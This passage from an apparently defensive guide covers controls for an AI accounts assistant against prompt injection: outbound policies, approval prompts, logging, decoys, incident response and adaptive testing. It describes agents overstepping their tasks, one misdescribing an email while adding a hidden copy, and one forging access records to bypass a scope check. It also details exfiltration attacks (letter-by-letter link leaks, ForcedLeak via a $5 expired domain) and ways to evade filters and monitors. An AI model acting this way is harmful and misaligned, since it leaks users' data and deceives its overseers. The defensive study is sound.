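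According to the project's documentation, reproduced in Openfort's *CrabTrap*, the proxy does not examine responses, so a hostile web page still reaches the agent. It also checks only the opening request of a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions, so later messages pass without inspection. The judge receives at most 16 kilobytes of a request's body. If the body is longer, CrabTrap cuts the rest and adds a warning. An attacker could put the stolen data after that point and hope the judge ignores the warning. If the judge fails to answer, CrabTrap denies the request by default.

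### Safe Url and links that carry secrets

An agent that browses the web needs more than a few hundred allowed destinations. OpenAI addresses this in ChatGPT with Safe Url, a check meant to detect when a link would send a third party something the assistant learned in a conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not just trusting well-known sites. Many of them redirect visitors, so a link can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

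Safe Url checks the exact address instead of the site. OpenAI keeps an index of public web pages, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts. If an address is in the index, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent may open it. If it isn't, the software either makes the agent find another source or warns the user. OpenAI uses the same mechanism for navigation in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research.

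An earlier rule, which was easier to beat, let ChatGPT open links only exactly as it found them, so it could not add stolen text to an address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that supplied a separate link for each letter, each digit and the space, 37 in all. ChatGPT spelled out a name by opening the link for each letter in turn, and the attacker read the name from the server's log. OpenAI fixed this on December 16, 2025. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used much the same trick against Claude, which could follow links on pages it had already opened. On his site, Paul told Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through the site's links letter by letter, and so obtained the user's name, employer and home city. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links it found on pages it had opened.

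The index makes this harder because an attacker's 37 pages must now be in it, though that is not difficult for someone who runs an ordinary website. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but says that leaking small amounts of data still seems straightforward. A larger site makes the leak faster. With 1,024 indexed pages, each visit can convey 10 bits of information. An eight-digit bank account number contains about 27 bits, so three visits in the right order would reveal it.

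Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would hinder an attacker with 37 pages, who needs the agent to reopen a page whenever a letter repeats, more than an attacker with thousands. He also warns that a check helps only in apps where developers have installed it, and an older version was missing from some of OpenAI's own apps.

In an accounts office, Safe Url would also interrupt legitimate work. Some suppliers email a private link to an invoice on their website instead of attaching the invoice. Such a link should not be in any public index, so the check would treat it as unverified.

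### Enforcement in the operating system

An agent that can run commands can reach the network or change files in many ways, and a filter on its tools may miss some of them. All of them go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files or send data. A check there applies however an attacker words the injection. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues built Argus, a system that makes such checks on Linux (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026).

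Argus records the user's request, and a model lists the files and sites named in it and what the agent may do with each. A request to summarize a report gives permission to read it but not to delete it. When the agent tries something risky, such as sending data out or deleting a file that existed before the session, Argus pauses the operation until it finds a matching permission. If simple comparisons can't determine whether a permission matches, a second model decides, so this design also includes a probabilistic check.

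Argus marks every process that has read a sensitive file, so it can link a password the agent reads in one command to an archive the agent uploads in another. When it rejects an operation, it ends only the program responsible, and the agent can continue with the task. After ten rejections, it ends the whole session.

Kashyap and colleagues tested four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. The attack rates below exclude 15 scenarios involving attempts to shut Argus down, none of which succeeded.

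| Model | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The published rate for GPT-5.1 with Argus is 38.9% because it is the only figure that includes the 15 shutdown scenarios. Excluding those scenarios from every figure lowers the average reduction from the published 28.6 percentage points to about 27.

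Argus did best against attacks that made the agent run an unusual command. It did much worse when the attack resembled normal work, such as reading a file or making a web request. On every model except Opus 4.7, between 53% and 80% of attacks in the three groups of such scenarios still succeeded. Six more scenarios probed Argus's own rules. Argus stopped all of these attacks on Opus 4.7, but half still succeeded on each of the other models.

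Argus took 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. Kashyap and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but they do not report how long each paused operation is delayed, which can include waiting for the second model.

With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61.1% of all 126 attacks, and CaMeL, the system that checks where each value came from, stopped 54.8%. The agent completed 98.2% of its tasks under Argus and 77.0% under CaMeL. The test put both systems at a disadvantage because one group of scenarios placed the attack in the user's own request, which both trust by design.

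Kernel enforcement suits a coding agent on a Linux machine better than it suits the accounts assistant. If the assistant sends all its mail through one approved service, a kernel rule that checks only the connection's destination cannot distinguish one recipient from another. An office that rents its assistant also cannot install anything in the vendor's kernel.

### ForcedLeak and the $5 domain

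A filter can work exactly as its owner configured it and still let data out. Agentforce, a Salesforce product, lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a way to steal those records, which they called ForcedLeak, through a public web form where potential customers leave their details.

The researchers filled in the form with instructions to look up the email addresses of the firm's other sales contacts and add an image to the answer, with those email addresses in the image's URL. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent read the instructions and followed them. Salesforce blocked images from unapproved sites, but its approved list still contained my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain for $5, and the stolen data arrived in their server's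 log.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce introduced a fix on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce recovered the domain and now also stops its agents from sending output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones. This second list needs the same upkeep as the first.

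An entry on such a list names a domain, but the firm is really trusting whoever owns that domain. Each entry therefore needs a person responsible for it and a date when it expires unless that person renews it. Short lists are safer and easier to check. If each domain had an independent 1% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a year, a list of 40 would have a 33% chance of containing at least one such domain, and a list of five would have about a 5% chance.

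The accounts office could suffer an email version of ForcedLeak. If one of its 120 suppliers goes out of business and the supplier's domain expires, anyone who buys the domain can receive mail at an address on the recipient list. The office should take suppliers off the list after a year without an invoice and confirm by phone before restoring one.

### An outbound policy for the accounts office

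The table sets out a policy for the assistant. Anything not listed is refused, and the clerks do the work in the last column.

| Traffic | What the software allows | Legitimate work it blocks or delays |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | Only the model provider, the mail server, the file store and the service that reads scanned invoices | Downloading an invoice from a supplier's website, or looking up a company |
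| Scanned invoices | Only attachments from the email in hand go to the scanning service | Converting older scans from the drive |
| Email recipients | A reply to the sender of the email in hand, if that exact address is on the supplier list | Answering new suppliers, or copying in a supplier's bookkeeper |
| Email text | Plain text from a few templates, with blanks for invoice and order numbers | Answering unusual questions |
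| Attachments | That supplier's own remittance slips | Sending copies of contracts or old statements |
| Timing | One reply per incoming email, held for 30 minutes of office time | Urgent replies |
| Shared links | None | Sending files too large to attach |
| Internal services | 20 files an hour, and proposals for changes to the supplier list | Large searches, such as a year-end review |
| Other agents | A reference number for a filed invoice, with no free text | Explaining an unusual order to purchasing |

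With attachment rules alone, an attacker who controls Northgate's mailbox could have the assistant copy the text of Northgate's contract into a reply. The templates prevent this by letting the assistant choose only a template and the numbers to put in it. The software checks each number against Northgate's records before sending. The attacker can still obtain Northgate's remittance slips, because the assistant's job includes sending them to that address.

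The clerks were already spending half an hour a day on drafts to people outside the supplier list. Suppose the policy also leaves them ten invoices a day to download from suppliers' websites, at three minutes each, and five unusual replies, at two minutes each. The total is then 70 minutes a day, or about 292 hours in a working year, which costs $8,750 at $30 an hour. Adding this to the $30,000 a year assumed earlier for controls raises the break-even chance of a compromise from 7.6% to 9.8%.

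The office can recover some of that time without weakening the policy much. Many unknown senders have simply left out an order number, and the software could send them all the same fixed request for it. The request has no blanks to fill in, so it can't carry stolen text. If ten of the 15 daily drafts only ask for an order number, the clerks save 20 minutes a day.

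## Human approval, monitoring and incident response

The accounts office's outbound policy blocks most of what an attacker would want the assistant to do and leaves the exceptions to a clerk. The office's security depends partly on how well clerks check those exceptions. Some attacks will get past both the software and the clerks, so the office also needs records that reveal attacks and a procedure for responding to them.

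### Actions that need a person's approval

The firm should require approval only for actions that could cause serious harm or are hard to undo, so that clerks keep reading the requests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises that designers or operators choose these actions. If the agent chose them, a compromised agent could decide that nothing it does needs approval. The guidance gives sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples, and recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

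In the accounts office, four kinds of action deserve a clerk's approval.

| Action | What the clerk needs to see | How the clerk can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing a new recipient | Every full address, including copies, the whole text and each attachment | Open the message it answers in the mail program |
| Reading more than 20 files in an hour | The number of files, their folders and the suppliers they concern | Compare them with the task a clerk gave |
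| Deleting or replacing a file | Its name, date and creator, and whether a backup exists | Open the file |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | The old and new account numbers, and the email that contained the new one | Phone the supplier on the number already on file |

Reading emails or files in bulk doesn't alter them, but the data may still leave later by another route. When a clerk is asked to approve a change of bank details, even an accurate approval prompt cannot show who owns the new account, so the clerk still has to check by phone.

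### What the prompt must show

Many agents describe the action in their own words when they ask for approval, and a compromised agent can leave out the harmful part. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested this with 15 current language models acting as approvers. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, both from the agent's description and from a card that software built from the tool call. They caught 30% of the attacks using the description and 98% using the card.

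In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description of the email mentioned only the boss. All 15 models approved the email when shown this description but refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients.

With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests. Placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages caused most of these refusals, and excluding those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. The experiment shows that the description lacked information an approver needs, but because no people took part, it doesn't show how many clerks would notice a second address on a card.

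The approval card should probably omit the agent's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. When the card included the agent's explanation beside the true details, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, as often as with the description alone. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. The language models were not misled this way, but a hurried human approver might be.

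The approval should cover only the action on the card. Similarly, under European rules for remote payments, a payer's approval code becomes invalid if the payee or the amount changes. In the accounts office, the software should store the exact email the clerk saw and send that version. If the assistant changes an address afterwards, it has to ask for approval again. When OpenAI's check on outgoing requests prompts users to confirm a transmission, it also shows them the exact data.

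An approval prompt that shows only a raw tool call can be as unhelpful as one with a misleading summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A clerk approving an email should therefore see "send 14 contracts to an address outside the firm", with the file names and the address, rather than a function name.

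### How often people approve without checking

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts.

Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing such prompts with Auto Mode. Still, the decline matches the findings of *Let the Agent Do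 It?* (2026), in which many software practitioners described giving up on reviewing agents' logs and changes because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants who did not work in software supervised an agent that handled email, purchases and personal data. The agent attempted 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task.

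Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. For example, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate is 32%. The agent in the study was overeager, and no attacker was trying to make its requests look routine.

People may also not realize they are checking badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident. The accounts office therefore can't rely on asking its clerks to find out how well they check.

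### Fewer prompts or automatic checks

Yan tested two ways of asking for approval less often. In one group, a model screened the actions first, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. The model referred all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had settled few decisions in advance.

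Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this study. The whole session took about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might still help over months of work. In the first group, the model flagged every out-of-task action but nearly half of them ran anyway, which is a reason for caution about referring doubtful cases to a person. The software should refuse actions the assistant never needs to take, without asking for approval.

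An automatic check can also make the decision instead of a person. In Anthropic's study, Auto Mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so human review would have added almost nothing. Human review might add more if the reviewer saw only a few serious cases.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything its tools returned. A hostile email therefore does not reach the classifier directly, and a compromised agent cannot argue that its action is safe. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of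 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

Those tests did not include attacks designed to get around the check, as Rehberger's was. The classifier also ignores what the tools returned, so it cannot trace where a value came from. If a clerk asks the assistant to update Northgate's bank details from its latest email, the tool call matches the request even when the account number is false. Anthropic does not recommend Auto Mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes changes.

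According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often give users only two options, repeated prompts or an automatic reviewer they can barely control. The accounts office has a third option because fixed rules settle most of its cases. If the software automatically sends the standard request for an order number, the office has ten or so decisions to make each day: about five drafts to new recipients, five unusual replies and an occasional change of bank details. Requiring approval for every file the assistant opens would add about 100 decisions a day.

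### What to log

A log has to record why an agent acted as well as what it did. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a hypothetical procurement agent that an attacker controls through a compromised tool. The agent changes contracts and approves payments under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the firm takes longer to notice the attack.

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and all its tool calls. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) also recommends logging details such as the model's version, the documents it retrieved and an identifier that links events across systems. It recommends keeping the model's exact output because running the model again on the same input may produce a different one.

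For each task, the accounts office should record:

- the time, and the clerk or event that started the task
- every text in the context, with its author and where it came from
- the model's version and exact output
- each tool call with all its arguments, including calls that the software refused
- the result, and the name of anyone who approved the action

Conventional logs are most likely to leave out where each piece of text came from. An investigator needs that information to find every task in which the assistant read a particular hostile email.

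The log will contain a copy of almost everything the assistant reads, so the office should protect it as carefully as the drive. The assistant does not need write access to the log. It should not have read access either, because the log also stores every hostile email, and reading it could bring one back into the assistant's context.

### Warning signs and decoy records

An attacker usually has to refine an attack, as most participants did in LLMail-Inject, and David C notes that failed tool calls may expose the attempt before it works. A single refused email to an unknown address may be a mistake, but three refusals in a week, all after messages from the same sender, deserve a closer look. Defenders will not see these failures if the attacker refines the attack on a private copy of the assistant.

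The office should also watch for file reads that the task does not explain. A supplier has four files on average, so the assistant has little reason to open ten while answering one supplier. It also has little reason to open another supplier's contract. Each attempt to contact a new destination should raise an alert, even if the mail server or proxy blocks it, because the assistant may still be compromised and try something else.

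Decoy records, or honeytokens, are fake items that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea and lists four kinds: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The accounts office could place ten fake contracts among the 600 files that the assistant can open. If an attacker got past the limit on each supplier's files and had the assistant open 60 of the 610 at random, it would have about a 65% chance of opening at least one decoy. Opening all 60 would take three hours at 20 files an hour. Tempting file names should raise that chance, since an attacker will not choose at random.

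The file store should send an alert when the assistant opens a decoy document. Some decoys instead contain a hidden link that contacts the owner when someone opens them, but *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that this typically fails with AI services, which strip out active content before the model receives the text.

Fake credentials can reveal a leak from the model's context. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the software that runs the tools keeps the real credentials and the model sees only fake ones, so a fake one in the agent's output signals a leak. *Optional Traps* (2026) studies decoys combined with a system that revokes access when an alert arrives. Its tests used AI agents as the attackers, so they are weak evidence about a hijacked office assistant. No decoy would reveal a false change of bank details, because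 that attack doesn't require the agent to read anything unusual.

### A detector that follows the attack chain

The office could also use a detector that reads incoming mail, such as the one Hashmi and colleagues published in September 2026. It estimates whether an email would get past a defence, trigger a tool call and produce the address and content the attacker wants. It combines these estimates with fixed rules and a check on whether the email asks for an action the user did not request.

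They measure it with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across five benchmarks, a new detector had a mean F1 of 0.406 at a setting designed to limit false alarms, compared with 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. A detector that catches a third of attacks and is right in half of its alarms has an F1 of 0.4. The new detector still misses many attacks, and at that setting it caught only 2.33% of those in a set from NVIDIA. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model, caught about 75% of them and had a higher mean F1 overall.

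The detector also did badly on new attacks. When the researchers drew training and test data at random from both phases of LLMail-Inject, the detector's predictor of fully successful attacks scored 0.167. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, it scored 0.000, and even the best possible alarm threshold would have raised that only to 0.024. Buyers should therefore ask whether a vendor tested its detector on attacks that appeared after the training data.

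Checks on tool arguments held up better. Once the assistant had called the email tool, the predictor of whether the address was the one the attacker wanted scored 0.939 on the later attacks, and the predictor for the content scored 0.814. These scores make the predictors look better than they are, because about 85% of such calls in the first phase used the address the attacker wanted. At that rate, a detector that always predicted a match would score about 0.92.

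A second measure, AUC, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.625 for the address and 0.668 for the content. The accounts office should still check the arguments, but this doesn't require prediction, because the mail server can look up the address in the supplier list.

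Judging an email by its text alone is hard because the wording does not show what the user has authorised. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests classifiers on pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause claiming authority. One classifier had an AUC of 0.43 and its successor 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

False alarms determine whether anyone will keep using a detector. Hashmi and colleagues tested theirs on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts with words that often appear in attacks, such as "ignore". Their text classifier, which is one part of the detector, flagged 65.2% of held-out texts from this set before it had trained on similar examples and 0.6% afterwards. Suppose that 20 of the accounts office's 300 daily messages resemble attacks, such as a supplier's request to ignore an earlier invoice. The expected number of false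 alarms from these messages is

20 × 0.652 ≈ 13 a day before the training

20 × 0.006 = 0.12 a day afterwards, or about one every eight days

If two hostile messages arrive each week and the classifier catches both, the first version also raises 65 false alarms, and clerks would soon ignore it. The second version raises fewer than two false alarms a week.

The training reduced F1 only slightly on another set of attacks, BIPIA, from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the alarm threshold instead worked much worse, and one version that reached a false-alarm rate of about 5% this way caught only 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks. At its strict setting, the complete detector flagged 2.06% of the harmless texts, which would mean about two false alarms a week in the accounts office. An alarm is a good reason to inspect a message, but the assistant should never get more permissions because no alarm was raised.

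### What to do after a compromise

Researchers have paid much more attention to preventing attacks than to cleaning up after them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature, of which 14 correct a compromised state and two help with recovery. The accounts office therefore has to adapt much of its procedure from ordinary incident response.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests judging severity by whether anyone accessed or shared sensitive data, whether the assistant changed records and whether the service still works. It also asks whether the incident is continuing and whether the assistant has broad permissions. If both are true, the office should suspend the assistant before investigating further.

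Suppose the hostile invoice from someone posing as a new supplier arrives before the firm has narrowed the assistant's permissions. The assistant has its own account and needs a clerk's approval to email new addresses, but it can still open all 40,000 files. At 10:40 on Wednesday, a clerk receives a request to approve sending 14 contracts to the supposed supplier. The clerk refuses and reports it.

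1. Suspend the agent. The administrator pauses the assistant from outside, cancels its scheduled runs and freezes any outgoing messages still in the queue. Purchasing's agent also stops, because the assistant forwarded the invoice to it. Clerks take over both inboxes.

2. Revoke its credentials. Existing tokens may keep working after the administrator disables an account, so the administrator cancels the ones for mail, files and the scanning extension individually. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also recommends turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation and making shared storage read-only.

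3. Preserve the evidence. The administrator copies the logs, the assistant's notes and settings, the contexts of its recent sessions and the unsent drafts. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making copies before containment, while *SoK* lists revoking credentials and blocking network traffic before taking snapshots. In this case the office can pause the assistant first, as long as pausing it does not erase its state. It must make the copies before it deletes or resets anything.

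4. Find the hostile message in every mailbox. The office searches by sender, by attachment and by phrases from the hidden paragraph, since the attacker may have used several addresses. It finds Monday's invoice and Wednesday's follow-up in the shared inbox, a saved copy on the drive, the copy in purchasing and another in a director's mailbox. It moves them all to a quarantine folder that no agent can read.

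5. Clear or restore the memory. The false note still describes the sender as an approved audit contact, so replacing the model would not end the attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should also cover summaries and other material derived from a bad entry. The office finds a summary that repeats the claim, restores Sunday's notes from a backup that the assistant could not change, and enters the genuine notes from this week by hand. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that a system can restore an earlier state correctly and still be insecure. For example, the restored state might include an approval that a clerk has since withdrawn.

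6. Trace what the assistant read and sent. The log shows that it opened the 14 contracts and three price lists on Monday. The software loaded the false note into every later session, so the investigator has to check all the assistant's work since then. This turns up a reply on Tuesday in which the assistant told the stranger which 14 suppliers had contracts with the firm. A clerk had approved it as a routine answer. The office also holds the next payment run until it has checked every recent change to the supplier list.

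7. Warn the people affected. The office tells purchasing and the director not to act on the invoice. A clerk phones the 14 suppliers, because the attacker now knows about their contracts and could use that knowledge to make a fraudulent email more convincing. The firm also asks a lawyer whether it must report the incident, since the rules and deadlines differ between countries and industries.

8. Restart with narrower permissions. The new credentials cover only the 600 files, and the software applies the limits on each supplier's records and on recipients. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends returning network and messaging rights in stages, after checking the new credentials and rules. For the first week, the assistant files invoices and writes drafts. If the logs show nothing unusual, it may then reply to known suppliers again.

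## Testing the controls

The accounts office should check that the new limits work before it lets its assistant write to suppliers again. To measure how much damage a compromised assistant could do, a scripted test replaces the model with a program that makes the most harmful tool calls it can. A whole-system test keeps the model and sends it hostile mail and files to measure how often an attacker can compromise it. The office needs both tests because a well-trained model with access to 40,000 files might resist nearly every hostile email and still lose all the files to one that succeeds.

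### Replacing the model with a script

The scripted test follows an idea from the security firm NCC Group. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) argued that designers should treat a language model as a potential attacker. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) turned this into an exercise of replacing every model in the design with an attacker and working out the impact.

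In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) ran such a test on a simulated shop. The test used fixed text, in place of a compromised model's output, to request that the shop's payout account be changed to the attacker's. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, made the change under its default settings because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own program, refused the same request because the account was not on a list the operator had written.

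The accounts office should test a copy of the system that has invented files and suppliers but keeps the real mail rules, file permissions and proxy settings. If a vendor hosts the assistant, a tester can use the assistant's credentials to make the calls by hand, though this does not test any checks inside the vendor's software. The script should run while the assistant handles a stranger's email, a supplier's email, and a clerk's request with no outside text. The outbound policy covers nine kinds of traffic, so these three cases give 27 combinations, each with several harmful calls to try.

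| Call during an email from Northgate | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Open every file on the drive in turn | Only Northgate's four files open |
| Send Northgate another supplier's remittance slip | Refused |
| Add a hidden copy to an outside address | Refused, whichever field holds the address |
| Put a sentence from a contract in the blank for an invoice number | Refused |
| Change Northgate's account number | The list stays the same and a clerk receives a proposal |
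| Save a note that Northgate's invoices need no check | Refused |

Any action that the controls let through is part of the assistant's blast radius. The test script should also try malformed values. Mellafe Zuvic's 48 variations, which included invisible characters and look-alike letters, exposed a flaw in an early version of ScopeGate. ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because software does not treat this special value as greater than any limit.

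Testing calls one at a time will miss attacks that combine several steps. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested agents on a service that held several customers' data. In one design, the agent named the customer whose data it was requesting, and the software checked whether the agent's credential covered that customer. The software granted all 26 out-of-scope requests because the credential covered more customers than the task did. The researchers then removed the agent's ability to name a customer. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around this by forging the record of which customers it could access.

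A script based only on the list of tools would have missed that route. The office should therefore also give a capable model the assistant's tools and documentation and tell it to do as much damage as it can inside the copy.

Baig and colleagues consider tests of injection success unnecessary for their design because its defence would hold even if the agent were completely compromised. That is a good argument for file access, but the accounts assistant keeps some permissions that an attacker could misuse, such as proposing new bank details to a clerk. A script also cannot measure whether a misleading summary would fool anyone, so the office needs the whole-system test too.

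### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The easiest way to test the whole system is to send the assistant a published list of attacks. But the conflicting results for Auto Mode showed that an agent can resist every attack on a prepared list and still be compromised by one designed for that agent.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested existing and newly developed attacks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models of its time. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The best attack that CAISI's testers developed for that model succeeded in 81%, on tasks they had not used while developing it.

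Even a few revisions help an attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one model attack another in 21 scenarios. The first message succeeded 0–1% of the time. When the attacker could read the responses and revise its message over 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 8.3–19.0%. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker gained by learning from the responses rather than by gradually weakening the defender's resistance.

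A fixed list is still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old hole.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, two against jailbreaking and ten against prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

Each attack repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, and revising the most promising ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods, which were the least reliable, use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search methods have a model rewrite the best earlier attempts. The fourth method was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

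The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
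| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | All cases tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | All cases tested |
| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

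Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every one.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the accounts office would lack. They had ample computing power, and their search against classifiers used the classifier's confidence score after each try. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages are not a fair way to rank them. For example, attacks on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Nasr and colleagues still think that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

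None of the 12 defences restricts what the agent's account may do, so the study is not evidence against limiting which files the agent can access or whom it can email. It does give strong reason to distrust a filter that a vendor has tested only on old attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that even a good test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Attacks on one task and attacks on many

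An attacker who knows what a user will ask an agent to do can tailor an email to that request. A stranger usually has to write an email that works whatever the user asks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared the two situations in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026). They tuned single-task attacks to one request and its surroundings. They tuned task-universal attacks on 18 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, then tested those attacks on a wider set of combinations.

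That set had 80 combinations from office work, banking, travel and team chat. For each attack, the researchers ran the automated search four times and tried each resulting text six times. The table shows the results for their stronger method, in which one model writes attacks and another scores them.

| Attack | Success rate, Qwen3-4B | Success rate, GPT-5 | Combinations broken at least once, GPT-5 |
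|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | About 14% |
| Task-universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30% |

Both models are now old, so the differences matter more than the rates. The two kinds of attack had nearly the same average against GPT-5, but the universal ones broke twice as many combinations, which the average alone would not show. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each harmful task, and found that repeating five attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

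The universal attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the tuning. Another method, which surrounds the attacker's request with near-meaningless text, transferred poorly between model families. Texts tuned on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readable attacks from Gray Swan's competition transferred much better, so the office should not expect switching models to protect it.

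Test results depend on the attacker as well as the target. When Hofer and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-mini to write the universal attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A tester with only the weaker attacker would have reported a much safer agent. Different attackers also expose different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks by pooling three attacking models as by using the best one alone.

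The accounts office should also check the mail server, file store and notes to confirm that an attack had an effect before counting it as a success. The model that scored attempts against GPT-5 was right in only 29% of the cases it marked as successful.

GPT-5 mostly ignored messages that claimed authority and ordered it to drop its task. It was more vulnerable to text that looked like part of the job. In one case, the attacker's payment details appeared on a bill as ordinary payment instructions. GPT-5 flagged the account number as unusual and asked for confirmation, but still included the details in its plan. An accounts office should therefore include plausible invoices among its test attacks.

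### How many trials a claim needs

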